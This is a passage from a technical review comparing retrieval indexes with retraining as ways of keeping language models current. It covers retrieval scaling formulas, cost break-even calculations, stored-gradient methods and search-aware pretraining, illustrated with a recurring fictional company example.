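The six models share one design and have between 30 million and 3 billion weights. The researchers trained them on up to 100 billion tokens of web text and filled indexes of up to 20 billion tokens with random passages from the same collection. In the main experiment, the models had not trained on any of the indexed text. The retriever fetched five passages of up to 900 tokens for each question. Nine tests covered science, general knowledge and everyday reasoning.

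The main measure was the perplexity of the correct answer, which is 1 if the model gives that answer a probability of 100% and rises as the probability falls. One formula describes the results:

L = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + L₀ − C × N^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × ln(1 + ηR)

- L is the perplexity. N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of indexed tokens, all in billions.
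- The terms with A and B shrink as the model and its training text grow, and α and β control how fast. L₀ is the perplexity that remains however large both become.
- The term with C is the improvement from retrieval. C controls its overall size, and η controls how quickly it builds up as the index grows.
- A positive δ means that smaller models gain more from retrieval. A positive ζ means that models with fewer training tokens per weight gain more.

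For ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the best fit has C = 0.00824, δ = 0.469, ζ = 0.162 and η = 1,000,000. The formula then gives these improvements:

| Weights | Training tokens per weight | Indexed tokens | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 1 billion | 0.114 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 10 billion | 0.133 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1 billion | 0.078 |
| 136 million | 10 | 1 billion | 0.290 |
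| 3 billion | 10 | 1 billion | 0.068 |

Making the index ten times larger adds only a sixth to the improvement. Across all the tests, an index with one token per weight gave a median of 91% of the largest gain measured with indexes of up to 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, a model with a billion weights needs an index of about a billion tokens.

A company can't use the rule to decide which documents to leave out of the index. Random web pages worked because many pages mention the same settled facts. Asked when anyone was last on the moon, one model answered "200 years ago" by itself and 1972 after the retriever had found pages about the Apollo program. To answer a question about Norvane's chief executive, a model needs one of the few pages that name Lee, however large the index is.

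The formula predicted held-out results with an average error of 6.3%. A simpler version, in which every model gains the same amount from retrieval, was off by 7.0%, so the gain depends only modestly on model size and training. In every test, the fitted η was the largest value allowed, so the data don't show how small an index can be before it stops helping.

### Indexing text the model has already read

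Singh and colleagues also filled indexes with text that the models had trained on. For models with 728 million weights or more, this produced 72% to 92% of the gain from unseen text. Training stores only part of a text in the weights, so a model still benefits from retrieving the text. The extra benefit of unseen text was largest for lightly trained models and generally approached zero as the training per weight increased.

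This is another reason, besides the lost history in Liu and colleagues' test, to keep older material in an index. But the 72% to 92% range doesn't apply to facts from after the cutoff, because the unseen text came from the same web collection as the training text and mostly covered the same subjects. The training text contains nothing about an appointment made after the cutoff, so the whole gain on a question about it has to come from a new passage.

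### How many training tokens an indexed token replaces

The researchers calculated how many training tokens each indexed token replaces. They measured a model's perplexity with retrieval and calculated how much training text would have produced the same perplexity without it. From that they subtracted the text the model had trained on, then divided by the size of the index. For example, if a model trained on 20 billion tokens with a 1-billion-token index does as well as one trained on 26 billion tokens without an index, each indexed token replaces six training tokens.

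| Test | 1 training token per weight | 10 per weight | 100 per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.06 | 9.14 | 11.20 |
| Natural Questions | 0.23 | 2.72 | 13.63 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.20 | 11.69 | 78.62 |

Above about five training tokens per weight (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4), an indexed token replaces more than one training token. Current models are far past that point, since all six in Öncel and colleagues' study had at least 555 training tokens per weight.

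The numbers in the table rise because additional training helps less and less, not because retrieval helps more. Once the training curve is nearly flat, matching a small gain from retrieval would take a huge amount of training text. On CommonsenseQA, where more training hardly improves the results, the figure is above 600 at every level of training.

Token counts also don't reflect how much computation each token needs. The researchers estimate that training on a token takes six operations per weight of the model, while indexing it takes two operations per weight of the encoder. Their encoder has 8 billion weights, so indexing a token takes 16 billion operations. For a model with fewer than about 2.7 billion weights, one training pass on the token takes less computation than indexing it. For a model with 8 billion weights, one pass takes three times as much computation as indexing, and one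 pass is rarely enough to teach the model a fact.

### Answer likelihood and accuracy

Retrieval reduced perplexity most in small, lightly trained models but improved accuracy most in large, heavily trained ones. Singh and colleagues found this by refitting the formula to the share of wrong answers on the six multiple-choice tests, which made both δ and ζ negative. For ARC Challenge, ζ changed from 0.16 to −0.82, so going from 10 to 100 training tokens per weight reduces the gain in perplexity by 31% but makes the gain in accuracy 6.6 times as large.

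Perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while accuracy depends on whether that answer is more probable than the other options. Suppose a question asks which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the retriever returns a page that mentions both carbon dioxide and oxygen. A small model might start with 1% for "carbon dioxide" and 2% for "oxygen", and the page might raise them to 5% and 6%. The correct answer is now five times as likely, but the model still chooses oxygen. A larger model might go from 30% and 32% to 45% and 20%, because it can infer from the page which gas plants absorb. Its probability for the correct answer rises by only half, but it now chooses carbon dioxide.

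The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that the pattern reversed once the measure compared the correct answer with the other options, even without counting right and wrong choices. Users care about accuracy, so in practice larger models probably benefit more from an index. The evidence covers only multiple-choice questions. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where models have to write the answer, the share of exact matches barely differed between models, and the researchers could not reliably fit the accuracy formula.

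### Beyond three billion weights

Singh and colleagues tested how well the perplexity formula extends to other sizes by leaving out one model size at a time. Predictions for the 3-billion-weight model, made from the smaller ones, had an average error of 5.3%, the lowest for any size. Predictions for the 30-million-weight model were off by 33.4%. The perplexity formula can therefore probably be trusted for models a few times larger than those in the study, such as one with 8 billion weights. The accuracy formula extends less well, with an average error of 16.9% on left-out sizes, compared with 11.0% for perplexity. The study doesn't support using either formula for models with hundreds of billions of weights, or at the training levels of current models, since none of its models had more than 150 training tokens per weight.

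In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked the references against databases. In three of the four model families, ten times as many weights raised the references' quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.22 to 0.24. Ten times as many publications on a topic raised it by about 0.08. Together, model size and the number of publications explained 60% of the variation in the score.

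Larger models therefore gain less from retrieval on well-documented subjects, and that gain should keep shrinking as models grow. Size doesn't help with events after the training cutoff, such as Lee's appointment. The general pattern in Singh and colleagues' results probably holds for large models, but the figures of 91% and five tokens per weight may not.

### When training costs less than retrieval

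Training costs money once per update, while retrieval costs a little for every question. Suppose retrieval adds 1,000 tokens to each prompt and the model costs $1 per million input tokens, which *AB-RAG* (2026) gives as the price of a Claude Haiku model. Retrieval then costs $0.001 per question. If a training run costs $10,000, the two cost the same at

questions = training cost / (added tokens × price per token) = 10,000 / (1,000 × 0.000001) = 10 million

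These questions have to arrive before the next update, because each update requires a new training run. With monthly updates, that means about 4 questions per second, day and night. With weekly updates it means 17, and with daily updates 116.

*TRACER* (2026) uses a formula of the same form for a different kind of training, which teaches an agent to drop old tool results from its prompt. The training cost $2,800 and saves about 39,000 tokens per session. At 1,000 sessions a day and $3 per million tokens, the savings cover that cost in 24 days. The skill stays useful when facts change, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the training every month.

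The result depends heavily on how much the system reads. The table uses token counts from *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) and *AgenticRAG* (2026) at the same price of $1 per million tokens. These totals include some text that a system without retrieval would also need.

| System | Tokens per question | Cost per question | Questions that cost $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption above | 1,000 | $0.001 | 10 million |
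| One BM25 search | 5,800 | $0.006 | 1.7 million |
| Agent with repeated searches | 52,300 | $0.052 | 190,000 |
| Agent that explores files | 226,000 | $0.226 | 44,000 |

Training can look efficient next to a system that reads many tokens, but a retrieval system that reads fewer may be the better comparison. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, a file-exploring agent scored 77.4 and a single BM25 search scored 74.7, but the agent used 39 times as many tokens.

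### What the calculation leaves out

The break-even point assumes that the trained model answers as well as the one with retrieval, which it usually doesn't. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, included the cost of wrong answers. They compared both methods on car manuals and quality reports from BMW and assumed that the company updates either system every seven days. Ignoring repeat attempts, their formula reduces to

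cost per question = running cost + cost of checking + (1 − accuracy) × cost of a human answer

If checking an answer costs $0.10 and a human answer costs $1, each additional percentage point of accuracy saves $0.01 per question, ten times the assumed cost of retrieval. Retrieval was the most expensive method to run but the cheapest overall, because people had to correct fewer answers. On the quality reports, an unadapted model cost $1.43 per question, more than the $1 for having a person do the work, because users spent time checking bad answers and trying again.

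At their prices, training may also be a small part of the cost of a trained model. For the manuals, encoding all the text costs about two cents and fine-tuning GPT-4o costs about $13, but hosting the fine-tuned model costs $1.70 an hour, or $286 a week. With ten manual sections per prompt, about 1,070 tokens, retrieval costs $0.003 per question at GPT-4o's price. The fine-tuned model therefore becomes cheaper to run at about 100,000 questions a week, if its lower accuracy doesn't matter.

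The calculation also omits these costs:

- Storage is usually minor. Singh and colleagues estimate that 20 billion tokens need about 4 gigabytes for compressed embeddings and their search structure, plus up to 80 gigabytes for the text.
- Latency favors training, since retrieval about doubled the inference time in WikiBigEdit.
- Re-evaluation is necessary after every weight change, because an update can turn correct answers into wrong ones. If a person checks 2,000 answers at $0.10 each, every update costs another $200. Adding a press release to the index doesn't require rechecking unrelated answers in the same way.

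### A refreshed reader over a daily index

Developers can combine the two methods by updating the index every day and retraining the reader every few months, mainly to compensate for retrieval failures. In StreamingQA, monthly fine-tuning of the reader added only 0.02 to 0.03 to F1 when the index was already up to date.

Liška and colleagues found that retraining helps most on questions whose answers contain names that were frequent in the 2020 news. On these questions, their retrained model beat the old one by 10 to 15 points without retrieval. Öncel and colleagues found that the advantage of their updated models grew steadily as the questions got closer to the present, and they suggest repeating short training runs periodically.

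In a system that combines training with retrieval, training has to justify its cost through better answers, because the developer pays for retrieval anyway. EntiGraph added about two percentage points to the accuracy of retrieval. If a wrong answer costs $1, that gain saves $0.02 per question, and a $10,000 training run pays for itself after 500,000 questions.

Retraining the reader leaves the index usable, as long as the developer doesn't change the encoder. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes a way to keep the old index even when the encoder changes. The method estimates how far the embeddings have shifted and reverses that shift in each new question's embedding, so that it matches the old index.

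### Retrievable Gradients

Another hybrid keeps the weight updates outside the model and fetches only those that fit the question. Su, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievable Gradients*, store a gradient for every passage. A gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change each weight so that the model would better predict that passage. The method changes only a small set of added LoRA weights, θ, and has three stages:

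1. Preparation. The researchers train the starting values of θ and the step sizes α on practice questions. The training rewards values for which one update from a passage lets the model answer a question about it without seeing the passage.
2. Storage. The system computes one gradient per passage of up to 200 tokens and stores it alongside the text.
3. Answering. The retriever finds the three best passages, and the system adds up their gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃ and sets θ′ = θ − α × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃). The model answers with θ′, and the system then restores θ.

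For Norvane, the gradient computed from the press release would change the model only while the model answers questions for which the retriever finds that release. Deleting the gradient would remove the update completely.

The table gives the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on nine tests of general knowledge, law and medicine. The averages combine accuracy and F1.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
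| No help | 50.3 |
| Continued training on the documents | 48.2 |
| Passages in the prompt | 51.3 |
| Practice questions | 58.8 |
| Practice questions, with passages in the prompt | 61.3 |
| Retrievable Gradients | 64.4 |
| Retrievable Gradients, with passages in the prompt | 67.3 |

Retrievable Gradients beat ordinary retrieval by 13 points, but its preparation stage uses practice questions from the same tests. Its lead is 3 points over a model that practiced on those questions with passages in the prompt, or 6 points when Retrievable Gradients also puts passages in the prompt. The stored gradients contain specific information, since random gradients from the same store helped only slightly. Without the preparation stage, the gradients made the answers worse than no help.

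Keeping the updates separate prevented the damage that accumulates in shared weights. In Su and colleagues' experiments, ordinary continued training reached an average F1 of 31.9 at 7,500 documents, then fell to 27.8 at 10,000. Their method rose from 37.7 at 2,500 documents to 44.1 at 10,000, partly because the larger store contained more of the passages needed to answer the questions. *User as Engram* (2026) found a similar contrast with individual edits to a model of 625 million weights. Recall stayed at 98% or above up to 1,000 facts when each fact had its own storage, but fell from 68% at 100 facts to 35% at 1,000 when the facts shared one table.

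Llama 3.1 8B took 28.3 milliseconds to answer a question unaided, 30.8 with stored gradients and 34.6 with passages in the prompt. Computing a gradient takes 84 milliseconds per passage, so 100,000 passages need about 2.3 hours on one GPU. Su and colleagues count a gradient as three times the work of reading the passage, and ordinary retrieval reads three passages per question. Stored gradients therefore save computation once there are more questions than passages. The most accurate version loses this saving because it also puts the passages in the prompt.

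The main drawback is storage. Each gradient takes a few hundred kilobytes even for the smallest model, which has a billion weights. At 300 kilobytes each, gradients for the 47.6 million passages of StreamingQA would take about 14 terabytes, compared with 146 gigabytes for the passages' embeddings. The preparation also has to cover the subject being tested. When prepared only on general questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 45.5 on medical tests, below its 59.7 without any help.

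Su and colleagues didn't test facts that had changed. If the retriever finds both the press release and last year's page, the two passages' gradients would push the model toward "Lee" and "Ito" at the same time, and simply adding them ignores which passage is newer. If the dated passages were also in the prompt, the model could at least compare them.

### Pretraining a model to look facts up

The division can also start in pretraining, by teaching the model to look facts up instead of memorizing them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, marked facts in Wikipedia text and moved them to a database of 54.6 million entries. An entry for Norvane would pair the company and "chief executive" with "Ito". During training, the model learns to write the lookup, but it isn't penalized for failing to predict the name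 that the database returns. Training therefore doesn't push the model to memorize "Ito", so when the entry is changed to "Lee", a memorized answer is less likely to interfere with the new one.

A model of this type with 382 million weights wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the claims were supported, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The approach works better for short facts than for questions that need a whole passage. In a test of completing factual statements, a version with 355 million weights scored 58.7%, while an ordinary model given retrieved Wikipedia articles scored 75.8%.

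Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, replaced the database with ordinary search. They inserted search queries and results into web text and trained models to predict the original text and the queries but not the results. Their 1.4-billion-weight model matched or beat an ordinary 3.3-billion-weight model on questions that require knowledge. It kept an advantage after both kinds of model were trained on examples of searching. It was also more likely than ordinary models to follow a passage that contradicted what it had learned.

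The search-trained models had weaker memory. Without a search tool, they did worse than ordinary models, partly because the inserted searches took up more than a third of the training tokens. The benefit of search training also shrank as the models got larger. When the researchers gave both kinds of model the same queries, written by a stronger model, the search-trained models did better at 400 million and 1.4 billion weights, but the ordinary model did better at 3.3 billion.
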